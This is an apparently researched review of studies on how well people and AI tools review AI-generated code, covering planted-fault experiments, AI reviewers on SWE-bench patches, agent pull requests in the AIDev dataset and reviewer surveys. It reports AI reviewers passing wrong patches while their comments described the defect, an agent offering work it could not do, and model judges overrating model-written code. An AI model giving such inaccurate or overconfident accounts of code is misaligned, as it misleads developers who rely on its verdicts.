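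The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Random guessing would reject about half of each, so the programmers had some ability to tell them apart. They reported similar confidence when judging correct and incorrect assertions, so a team couldn't pick out the mistaken approvals by asking reviewers how sure they were.

The 49% is close to the catch rates for ordinary bugs in the experiments by Fregnan and Braz and their colleagues, which involved no AI. Researchers choose which faults to plant, and they have good reason to avoid ones that everybody or nobody would find. A rate near the middle partly reflects that choice, so it doesn't mean that people catch half of all faults.

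A better comparison would use the same faults with and without AI, and the materials for it exist. Three of the four snippets that Butler and colleagues used at Microsoft came from experiments on ordinary code review by Spadini and colleagues, one from a study of test-driven review and two from a study of how existing comments affect reviewers. The Microsoft engineers reviewed these three snippets 1,341 times. Matching their comments to the seeded bugs would give separate catch rates for code labelled as AI-assisted and the same code without AI.

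### Security flaws in generated code

Programmers who check their own generated code also miss many problems. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which participants programmed with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw that the generated code took a user's identity from data the user had sent, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer mentioned attacks that flood a server with requests. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still contained flaws.

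The sessions were not tests with the same flaw planted in each, so two out of 14 is not strictly a catch rate. But it fits an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had proposed to improve the security of open-source projects. The agents' code often repeated a few known weaknesses, such as injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands through a program's input. Projects merged many of these changes and rejected others over minor issues. The authors conclude that reviewers often miss such weaknesses. That is likely, although some reviewers may have noticed a weakness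 and accepted it.

In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 65% of reviewers found a database injection flaw in handwritten code. The participants knew they were in a study and had one small change to read, which probably explains some of the contrast.

### Reviewing after an AI tool has gone first

Many teams now have an AI tool comment on a code change before a person reviews it. This could help by giving the reviewer a list of possible problems to start from, but the reviewer could also stop looking for problems after checking that list.

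Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared reviews with and without such a list. They planted 48 issues in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. The issues included logic bugs, duplicated code and documentation that didn't match the code. Most made the code harder to maintain. The researchers left out obvious faults, such as ones that crash the program.

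The analysis covers 72 reviews by 29 developers, with 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the first, the developers worked alone. In the second, they started with a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started with a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written that review but presented it as the work of an AI tool.

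Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, whether they worked alone or began with ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT had already found 42% on average, so the developers who began with its review added few issues of their own. If they had kept what ChatGPT found and caught half of the rest, they would have found about 71%.

One explanation is that the issues ChatGPT missed were also harder for people to find. ChatGPT's list also seems to have narrowed the developers' search. Developers working without it commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started with it commented on 371 and tended to stay on the lines ChatGPT had flagged.

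Final reviews that began with ChatGPT's comments were longer, reporting 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 for developers working alone. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the additional ones ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. One of its additional comments praised a method's logic and suggested explaining it better. It also missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

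Developers who received the complete list usually kept all of it, so their reviews included nearly every planted issue. They still took about as long as those working alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of AI review made developers more confident.

The finding of no benefit is less certain than the two medians suggest. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding an issue is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. For a developer who finds 50% of issues alone, the range is about 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's help. The study also used handwritten programs and GPT-4, which today's AI reviewers outperform. The complete list gives some idea of the effect of a much better tool. Reviewers would find more issues because the tool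 had already found them.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own comments. They didn't test this order, but it would give a team two separate searches of the code.

### What a catch rate means for a team

To illustrate these percentages with invented numbers, suppose the shop's developers submit 200 changes in a month, 20 of them faulty. A reviewer who catches 60% of the faulty changes and queries 15% of the 180 sound ones would catch 12 faulty changes, let the other 8 be merged, and make 27 needless queries.

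His review is useful because it cuts the share of faulty changes from 10% of those submitted to about 4% of those merged. But 27 of his 39 objections are mistaken. An author who knows this may start to argue with his objections, including the 12 that are right, instead of checking them.

Now suppose the team starts using a coding agent and submits 400 changes, 40 of them faulty. The reviewer has less time for each, and his catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. He catches 16 of the 40, and the other 24 get merged, three times as many as before. If he had kept catching 60%, only 16 would have been merged. So the higher volume accounts for 8 of the 16 additional faulty changes merged, and the lower catch rate for the other 8.

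The shop could add a second reviewer instead. Suppose she also catches 60% of faults and queries 15% of sound changes among the original 200. If the two make their mistakes independently, she catches about 5 of the 8 faulty changes that he missed, and about 3 get merged. Needless queries rise from 27 to about 50.

But reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. If neither reviewer knows that level 2 customers should get a discount, both will approve the condition "greater than 2". When both miss the same plausible faults, the second reviewer hardly reduces the 8. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on what she knows or does that the first doesn't.

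### AI reviewers on patches that had passed the tests

Some teams use an AI tool as the second reviewer or the only one. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on code changes that looked correct but weren't.

The study used 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. Each patch was meant to fix a real problem someone had reported. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of such problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems program. A stricter set of tests, SWE-ABS, and a later check of the labels divided the patches into 55 wrong and 35 correct.

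The AI reviewer received the problem report, the code and the patch. It could run the program and write its own tests, but had no access to the internet, the official solution or the tests used to label the patches. Its instructions were to fail only patches that left a requirement unmet or had a functional defect that mattered. Each model reviewed every patch at three "effort" settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers.

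| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
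| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Every model did better with more effort, although Sonnet's improvement was not statistically clear. At low effort, Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 reviews and approved all 18 patches, six of which were wrong.

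The models rarely rejected correct patches, so they raised fewer false alarms than the programmers who judged assertions. The two catch rates are not comparable, because every wrong patch the models reviewed had already passed one set of tests. An AI reviewer would probably catch a larger share of ordinary faults.

Shen and colleagues also calculated how such a reviewer would affect a project in which 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong. Opus at high effort would raise the share of merged patches that are correct from 83.3% without review to 91.2%.

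The experiment also gives a rough test of whether a second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's. Opus at medium effort let through 26 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort let through 28. They had 21 of these in common, compared with about 13 if their errors had been independent. Haiku stopped only 5 of the 26 patches that Opus missed, or 19%, compared with 49% of all wrong patches. If the shop's second reviewer also stopped only 19% of the faulty changes the first one missed, six or seven would still be merged instead of three.

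Asking the same model again may help even less. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and gave the same verdict on all 20.

### Whether the wrong patches were really wrong

Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check every batch of code before developers upload it, so they have a commercial interest in AI review looking worthwhile. Their main finding, that none of the settings is a strong safeguard, does not obviously serve that interest. They also published their data and registered their plan for Opus in advance, but the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

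Some of Shen and colleagues' decisions favoured the reviewers. After collecting the verdicts, they rechecked all 90 labels against written rules. They changed eight patches from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong, with Shen making the final decision on each. Opus at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches under the revised labels, compared with 55% under the original ones. They report both sets of results, and in both, Opus made fewer errors at effort levels above low.

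A larger doubt, in the opposite direction, is that a reviewer may be right to accept a patch that fails SWE-ABS's stricter tests. SWE-ABS derives these tests from the official solution, so they can require behaviour that the problem report never mentioned. According to a later analysis, the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches counted as wrong. It did not require it for 32 and was unclear for 14. The other three patches failed no test.

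On the six clear cases, Opus and Sonnet at high effort each accepted one wrong patch and Haiku accepted two. That is a much better record, but six patches are too few to give a reliable rate. Another weakness is that Opus itself decided what each report required. If it misread a report while reviewing a patch, it could easily make the same mistake when judging whether the test was fair.

Reviewers sometimes find a fault and still approve the patch. Across all models and settings, the AI reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. The reviewers may have approved these patches because the problem report didn't seem to require the correct behaviour. People do this too, like the participant in the shoe-shop experiment who defended a page despite its invented reviews.

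A developer who sees only the AI reviewer's "pass" would miss the warning in those 111 reviews. They would need to read the comments to decide whether the defect mattered.

### Faults that need outside knowledge

AI reviewers do well on bugs they can recognise from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on small Python functions, each with one planted bug. The first set contained five textbook boundary mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule for century years. Claude found all five in every run.

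Other functions had bugs that a reviewer could recognise only with knowledge of the program's field. Detection rates for these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates or similar values between known points. In all five reviews, the AI reviewer raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct. Detection rates for a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%. The experiments are small, but they show that repeated AI reviews could all miss the same bug.

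The discount that skips level 2 could belong to either group, depending on whether the AI reviewer has the shop's rule.

Results for security are mixed. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot's review feature on code samples with known vulnerabilities. The feature often missed serious ones, including database injection, and commented mostly on style and typos. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could find vulnerabilities in code they had written. The models flagged 70 (79%) of the 89 samples, all of which a mathematical checking tool had already proved vulnerable. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw, flagged none of them.

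The instructions may explain part of this difference. The second group of models were directly asked to look for security problems, much like the participants in Braz and colleagues' experiment on their second reading. The 79% also does not measure false alarms. Every sample was vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

### Why passing tests and tidy code mislead

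A passing test is good evidence about the cases it covers. Developers and coding agents usually revise a change until its tests pass, which removes the faults the tests can detect and leaves the others. Nearly every change that reaches a reviewer has therefore passed its tests, so a pass doesn't help the reviewer tell sound code from faulty code.

Many faults can remain. Shen and colleagues report that SWE-ABS rejected 2,682 of 14,446 patches (18.6%) that had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. The new tests can be strict and probably rejected some correct patches, so the true share of wrong patches may be lower.

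Tidy code misleads reviewers in a similar way. When people write code in a hurry, unclear names and missing comments often accompany the mistakes, so experienced reviewers learn to slow down where the code looks careless. A language model produces neat names and fluent comments whether or not the logic is right, so reviewers don't get that warning when the logic is wrong.

There is some evidence that people respond to such surface features. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a JavaScript problem, with or without explanatory comments, and measured how closely the programmers' final code resembled the generated code. The comments significantly affected how much of the generated code the programmers adopted, whatever their expertise. Comments can also help a reader check code, so the result doesn't prove that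 the programmers were careless.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about how they program with AI. All but one had accepted generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. Those who read more carefully were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68), and they reported accepting buggy code less often (−0.53). These results are self-reported and cover only people checking their own work. Some careless readers may also have bugs they haven't noticed, in which case the real link between careless reading and bugs would be stronger.

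*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites several other studies in which people judged code by its readability, plausibility or test results instead of its correctness.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that language models judging code were more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people, which they tended to underrate. The paper suggests that handwritten code may look less natural to a model. When the models approved faulty code, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that they had overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for empty values that the task description had requested.

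Opus's memory of the official solutions may also have made it worse at reviewing patches in the Django experiment. Shen and colleagues tested whether it could reproduce these solutions from the problem reports alone, and for 38 of 67 problems it reproduced every line they scored. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems it remembered fully and 31% for those it remembered partly, even though remembering a solution should have helped it notice where a patch differed. It may have approved patches because they resembled the solution it remembered, but the problems it remembered fully may also have been harder to review.

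## Who reviewed 33,596 pull requests opened by AI agents

Participants in a code review experiment have agreed to read the code, but a pull request opened by a coding agent in an open-source project may never receive a comment. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened among 33,596 agent-opened pull requests from the AIDev dataset.

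*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset, which covers almost a million pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The 33,596 pull requests come from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users star projects they like), for which the dataset also includes comments and reviews. The data end on 1 August 2025, so they show how projects treated agents early on.

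### Separating people from bots

Some bots post from accounts that GitHub lists as ordinary users. Duma and colleagues inspected AIDev's human sample for accounts with "[bot]" in their names and pull requests that mentioned a tool such as Copilot or Claude. They removed 1,044 mislabelled pull requests, about one in six, and kept 5,574. They also checked by hand commenters who had names such as "ci" or "automation" and at least ten comments, and removed more than 1,100 comments from the human group.

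They then sorted the remaining human comments by their wording. A comment that combined an agent's name with a verb such as "fix" or "test" counted as a command to an agent. A comment such as "/rebase" counted as a command to automation, and everything else counted as human review. The sorting matched hand labels for 772 of 800 comments (96.5%).

That accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds because the last category includes both detailed criticism of the code and remarks like "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Duma and colleagues planned to separate evaluation from such remarks, but gave up because annotators often disagreed about which was which.

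### The headline and the comparison within projects

Of the 33,596 pull requests, 20,621 (61%) had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that did, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers and 31% had both. (The text gives 40% for the last group in one place, but the counts support 31%.)

Of the pull requests, 84% had no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) gives this share as 61%, but 61% is the share that neither humans nor AI tools reviewed.

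Some projects rarely comment on anyone's changes, so neither figure shows that people neglect agents' work in particular. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both. In those projects, 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of people's. But among the reviewed pull requests, only 8% of agents' had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of people's.

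The table recalculates their counts as shares of all pull requests, including those without a review.

| Recorded reviewers | Agents, all projects (33,596) | Agents, shared projects (9,616) | People, shared projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Human only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

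In the shared projects, at least one person commented on 2,896 of the 9,616 pull requests opened by agents (30%) and 1,718 of the 5,574 opened by people (31%). On the agents' pull requests, though, people usually commented alongside an AI tool.

This is compatible with the 61% because the shared projects contain only 29% of the agents' pull requests. Of the 23,980 in other projects, 74% had no review and 10% had a human comment. The 61% figure mostly reflects these other projects, and Duma and colleagues had no human pull requests from those projects for comparison.

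It also reflects how people used Codex. Kraishan (2026) reports in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, and that AIDev has review records for only 5.4% of those, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that Codex's commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login. Many of these developers may have read the change before opening the pull request and seen no reason to comment on it afterwards.

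### Comments that give the tool an instruction

People's comments on agents' and humans' pull requests differed more in content than in frequency. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on humans' pull requests. Commands to automation made up another 9% on agents' pull requests and 5% on humans'.

The split between commands and other comments is a poor guide to who read the code carefully. A reviewer who noticed that the shop's discount skipped level 2 might write "@copilot fix the condition", which would count as a command. If a colleague wrote "lgtm" without reading the code, that would count as human review.

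Although the 30% and 31% are nearly equal, people wrote fewer comments on agents' pull requests when commands are left out, about 43 for every 100, compared with 74 for every 100 human pull requests. Some of the 74 may be authors answering questions about their own work, since Duma and colleagues do not mention excluding authors' comments. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

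### What a missing comment means

Duma and colleagues treated every pull request without a comment as unreviewed, though they acknowledge that a maintainer may have read and silently approved it. They may also have missed recorded reviews, because their total of 39,122 comments exactly matches the number in AIDev's table of general discussion comments. AIDev stores 28,875 review verdicts, such as approvals, and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code in separate tables.

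If Duma and colleagues used only the discussion table, as the match suggests, they would have counted a pull request with ten criticisms of specific lines but no general comment as unreviewed. They found human comments on 5,350 pull requests, while *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) started from 94,865 AIDev records and found feedback on 7,408. The two studies filtered their records differently, so the gap only hints at what the discussion comments leave out.

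The AI reviews may be overcounted. Duma and colleagues' totals for agents and people add up to all 39,122 comments, which leaves no separate group for ordinary bots. A bot's routine message about test coverage therefore seems to count as an AI review.

Even a real AI review usually leaves the decision to someone else. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), 281 pull requests had only AI reviewers, which commented but never formally approved or rejected a change. Projects merged 127 of them (45%), compared with 68% of pull requests that had comments from human reviewers only. A person or an automatic rule merged those 127 with no human review on record.

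Duma and colleagues did not check whether the reviewers found errors, so the 30% does not measure how many errors review catches. Experiments with deliberately inserted faults suggest that even people who read a change closely often miss errors.

### Why studies of the same projects disagree

The many published studies of AIDev have conflicting results. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that some found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, while others found higher acceptance for certain agents. The results depend on which agents, projects and cut-offs the researchers chose. Kraishan's counts show how much the choice of agents matters.

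| Pull requests opened by | Number | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% |
| The other four agents | 11,797 | 51% |
| All five agents | 33,596 | 71% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% |

Depending on the agent, the projects in this table accepted agents' pull requests more often than people's, slightly less often or far less often. Review effort also varied by agent. Among pull requests with review records, Copilot's had 3.6 human reviews on average, while Codex's and Devin's typically had one or two.

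Researchers also disagree about what counts as taking part. Khelifi and colleagues reported far higher rates of human intervention than Duma and colleagues' 30% and 31%, but they counted many kinds of action besides comments.

It is unclear who the author of an agent's pull request is. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analyzes 2,860 projects that had both kinds of pull request. The researchers determined who took part in reviewing each project's merged changes, then averaged the results across projects.

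| People taking part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer responsible for it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' pull requests that had an independent reviewer depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the developer who asked the agent for the code, she is checking her own work when she reads it, and 25% of agents' pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the agents' figure rises to 66%.

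The first view is more useful for judging oversight. She didn't write the condition, so she may read it with fresh eyes, but she could easily miss a mistake that began in her own request. The 25% figure is a better estimate of how often someone without her assumptions took part.

### Whether reviewers are becoming less careful

The same analysis found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The share for pull requests opened by humans stayed near 14%. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, people skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that they chose what to review based on risk.

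In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests opened by agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

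Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many uneventful reviews. The size of the pull requests didn't change much, and approval of human pull requests fell over the same months. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. Several agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less. Developers may also have learnt to give agents more suitable tasks.

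The two trends could both be real, although *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* presents them as running in opposite directions. One is about whether anyone reviewed a change, and the other is about what regular reviewers did during a review. A project could start reviewing every agent's pull request but spend less time on each. The periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, before most of the decline in unreviewed changes.

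### What people say about agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, the source of the earlier figures on rejected AI suggestions, examines 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation starts with a comment on particular lines of code, a kind of comment that Duma and colleagues' count may have missed. People started 116,874 conversations about human-written code but only 6,519 about agents' code. AI tools started the rest, nearly all of which were about human-written code.

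A language model sorted the opening comments by type, and its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 383. About half of people's comments suggested improvements, whether a person or an agent had written the code. The clearest difference was in questions and other attempts to understand the change, which made up 31% of comments on human-written code and 17% on agents' code. Reviewers of agents' code were more likely to suggest a change without asking anything or naming a weakness (33%, compared with 12% for human-written code).

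One explanation is that reviewers may doubt that an agent's answer would explain why it chose a condition, as a colleague's would. But reviewers also use questions to find out whether the author misunderstood the shop's discount rule. If they ask fewer because they expect no useful answer, they may miss faults that aren't visible in the code.

Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer on average. Some of the extra length had little to do with the code. In one project, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it couldn't. The reviewer eventually asked it to "tell me *before* you offer to do something that you cannot do".

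The researchers also report that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led directly to a related change, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. These figures are not comparable, so they don't show that agents ignored most criticism. The 47.6% covers nearly all conversations about human-written code, because almost all of them ended without an AI tool joining in. The 17.5% leaves out any change made after an agent replied, and agents replied in two-thirds of the conversations about their code. Of the remaining third, roughly half (17.5 out of about 33) led to a change, similar to the share for human-written code.

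The study also has a weakness that affects most research on GitHub. The researchers identified agents by their accounts, so they counted a person who pasted in an AI tool's comment as a human reviewer, and code that a developer had generated and submitted under their own name as human-written.

### Fixes and reverts after the merge

If reviewers were letting more faults through in agents' code, more problems should appear after the merge. Results from 2026 studies conflict on whether this happens.

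Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that fixed an earlier one. They collected fixes merged within 30 days that touched the same file, then had a language model judge whether each repaired the earlier change. A person agreed with the model on 54 of 60 fixes it identified. Over the same period, 74 of 2,012 merged pull requests from agents (3.7%) needed such a fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 from humans (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

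In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in Python projects, looking for commits that had introduced bugs. Agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant.

Kraishan measured how often developers reverted, or undid, a change within 90 days. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people, while the other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Kraishan identified reverts by looking for commits with revert-like messages that touched the pull request's most-changed file. Undoing someone else's change to that file would apparently count too, so frequently edited files could inflate the rates.

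The two measures rank the agents differently. Codex had the fewest reverts in Kraishan's data but the most verified fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data (5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin). Developers may fix Codex's small mistakes and revert Devin's larger ones, or the difference may come from which projects each study chose and how it identified problems.

Few studies connect these outcomes to the review. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that faster merging and higher acceptance of agents' bug fixes were not consistently associated with better code afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found no clear evidence that AI-authored changes were followed by more bug fixes at one company.

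Across all projects in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, the agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and drawn fewer review comments and verdicts, as one would expect if review prevents bugs. But among pull requests in the same project, the pattern reversed. A pull request with ten times as many comments and verdicts as another had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, after adjusting for the number of files.

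The reversal probably reflects how difficult the changes are. A change to the shop's payment system will attract more comments than a corrected typo, and it is also more likely to contain a fault that everyone misses.

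## Two companies where generated code outran the reviewers

A volunteer on an open-source project can leave an agent's pull request unanswered indefinitely, but in a company the author usually needs the change for her own work and will ask again the next day. Two studies from 2026 looked at reviewers in companies where AI coding tools were freely available. Newman and colleagues asked the reviewers, so most of their results are the reviewers' perceptions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* used another company's records, which show how many changes people reviewed but not how closely they read them.

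### What reviewers say they receive

Newman and colleagues describe their company only as large and multinational. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the research during an internship there. They interviewed 24 developers, choosing most of them because they had commented on an unusually large number of pull requests. They then emailed a survey to 28,130 randomly selected people who had recently commented on a code change, and 2,590 answered at least the opening questions in July and August 2026.

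Far fewer people answered the questions about what has changed, because only those who had worked in the industry before their colleagues used AI could make the comparison, and each of them saw only some of the questions. Each row of the "more often" and "less often" columns below is based on 275 to 317 answers. The remaining respondents in each row reported no change.

| What the reviewer experienced | More often than before AI | Less often | At least half the time now |
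|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% | 47% |
| The author could not explain a change when asked | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | 35% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% | 41% |
| Extra time spent on poorly explained changes | 42% | 25% | 34% |
| Code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% | 27% |
| Problems the author should have caught | 35% | 28% | 31% |
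| No evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% | 40% |
| The author's response did not address the comments | 24% | 31% | 14% |
| The same mistakes across many pull requests | 24% | 32% | 23% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% | 33% |

The small difference in problems the author should have caught could be due to chance, and there was no difference in evidence of testing. The other differences are statistically clear.

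One interviewee described a subtly wrong fix by an AI tool. It solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how almost everyone viewed their mail, and the team realised this only after the merge. Like the discount that skips level 2, the code worked for the case somebody had thought of.

Reviewers were asked how often they came across generated code with subtle mistakes, so the 40% does not show that generated code is wrong more often than handwritten code. Someone who reviews twice as many pull requests will come across twice as many subtle mistakes even if the share of faulty changes stays the same, and they still have to catch the extra ones.

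Most reviewers seem to be handling more code than they can comfortably read. Of 911 respondents, 62% agreed that keeping up had been difficult over the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Compared with before AI, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Another question found that 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before (24% disagreed), and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed). One interviewee said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

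The eye-tracking experiment showed that reviewers' accounts of their own attention are only a rough guide. But people have little reason to exaggerate when they admit that a review was less thorough than they wanted, so vanity probably did not inflate the 47%.

### How a skipped check becomes a colleague's work

Suppose the shop's developer asks a coding agent to write the member discount, sees the tests pass and opens a pull request without reading the code. Reading it would have taken a few minutes, and since she knows the discount rule, she would have had a good chance of noticing that "greater than 2" leaves out level 2.

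Her colleague doesn't know the rule and has to look for it. He also has to work out whether the task required the second function that the agent added. He asks her why level 2 gets no discount. She never thought about the condition, so she can't answer and pastes his question into the agent. The agent rewrites the function, and he has to read the new version from the start. She has saved a few minutes, but he has lost perhaps an hour and the change has waited another day.

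Several interviewees described parts of this sequence. One said that when he asked authors why they had done something, they said the AI had done it and they had left it that way. Another tried and failed to guide an author's agent through review comments, and complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". A third often asked authors whether they had meant to include some piece of code, and they often said no. In the survey, 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

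Reviewers can also no longer rely on an author's track record to decide how closely to read. One interviewee used to review less rigorously when she knew that the author usually wrote working code. She now gives every change the scrutiny she would give an intern's, because she can't tell how much of it the author has thought about. This is sensible, but she doesn't save any time when the author is careful.

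The company's incentives may encourage authors to skip their own check. Interviewees mentioned pressure to merge a certain number of pull requests, such as three a week, and thought that managers underestimated how long review took. One interviewee said of authors in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". If a performance review counts merged changes, the author gets credit for the change, but the hour a colleague spent reviewing it isn't counted.

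Developers also used to learn from review, and this benefit seems to be shrinking. In the survey, 62% said that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring (19% disagreed), and 50% said it had become less valuable for learning new ways to code (28% disagreed). A software architect who had wanted to teach through his comments now felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the whole program (43% agreed and 38% disagreed).

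If the author hasn't understood the code for discounts and her colleague has only skimmed it, nobody at the shop can quickly explain it to a customer who complains after the merge.

### Where the survey and the interviews disagree

The interviewees described increasingly careless authors. They saw the same mistakes repeatedly, found problems authors should have caught and received revisions that missed the point of their comments. The survey only partly supports this. Reviewers did not clearly report more problems that the author should have caught, and they reported fewer repeated mistakes and fewer responses that ignored their concerns. They were also less likely than before to feel that authors disrespected their time.

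Newman and colleagues point out that most interviewees had very heavy review loads, while the survey sampled reviewers at random. One of the two repositories where they recruited interviewees also contained a lot of old code, where AI tools tend to copy outdated patterns. The interviews may therefore describe the worst-affected reviewers fairly accurately, but not the typical reviewer.

Pull request descriptions show how both accounts could be true. Nearly half of the respondents said descriptions lacked needed context less often than before. An AI tool can write a full description of any change in seconds, even for authors who used to write one line. But interviewees complained that these descriptions often left out why the author had made the change. A reviewer could easily receive a better description than in 2022 from an author less able to answer questions about it.

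The survey's pattern may also have arisen because authors ran AI review on their changes before submitting them, which would remove many obvious faults and leave the subtle ones for human reviewers. Of the respondents who answered a question about such practices, 69% had done this or seen it done. This explanation is a guess, because the survey did not connect the practice to the faults that reviewers found.

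All these comparisons depend on memory, and for some respondents the time before AI was several years ago. Only 9% of the people who received the email gave usable answers. Reviewers annoyed about their workload may have been more willing to respond, or they may have been too busy to do so.

### Why AI review did not shorten the queue

AI review was already routine at the company. Of the 2,590 respondents, 93% had seen comments from an AI review bot and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Most said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, versus 4% who said it had made them worse) and made them faster (68%, versus 11% who said slower).

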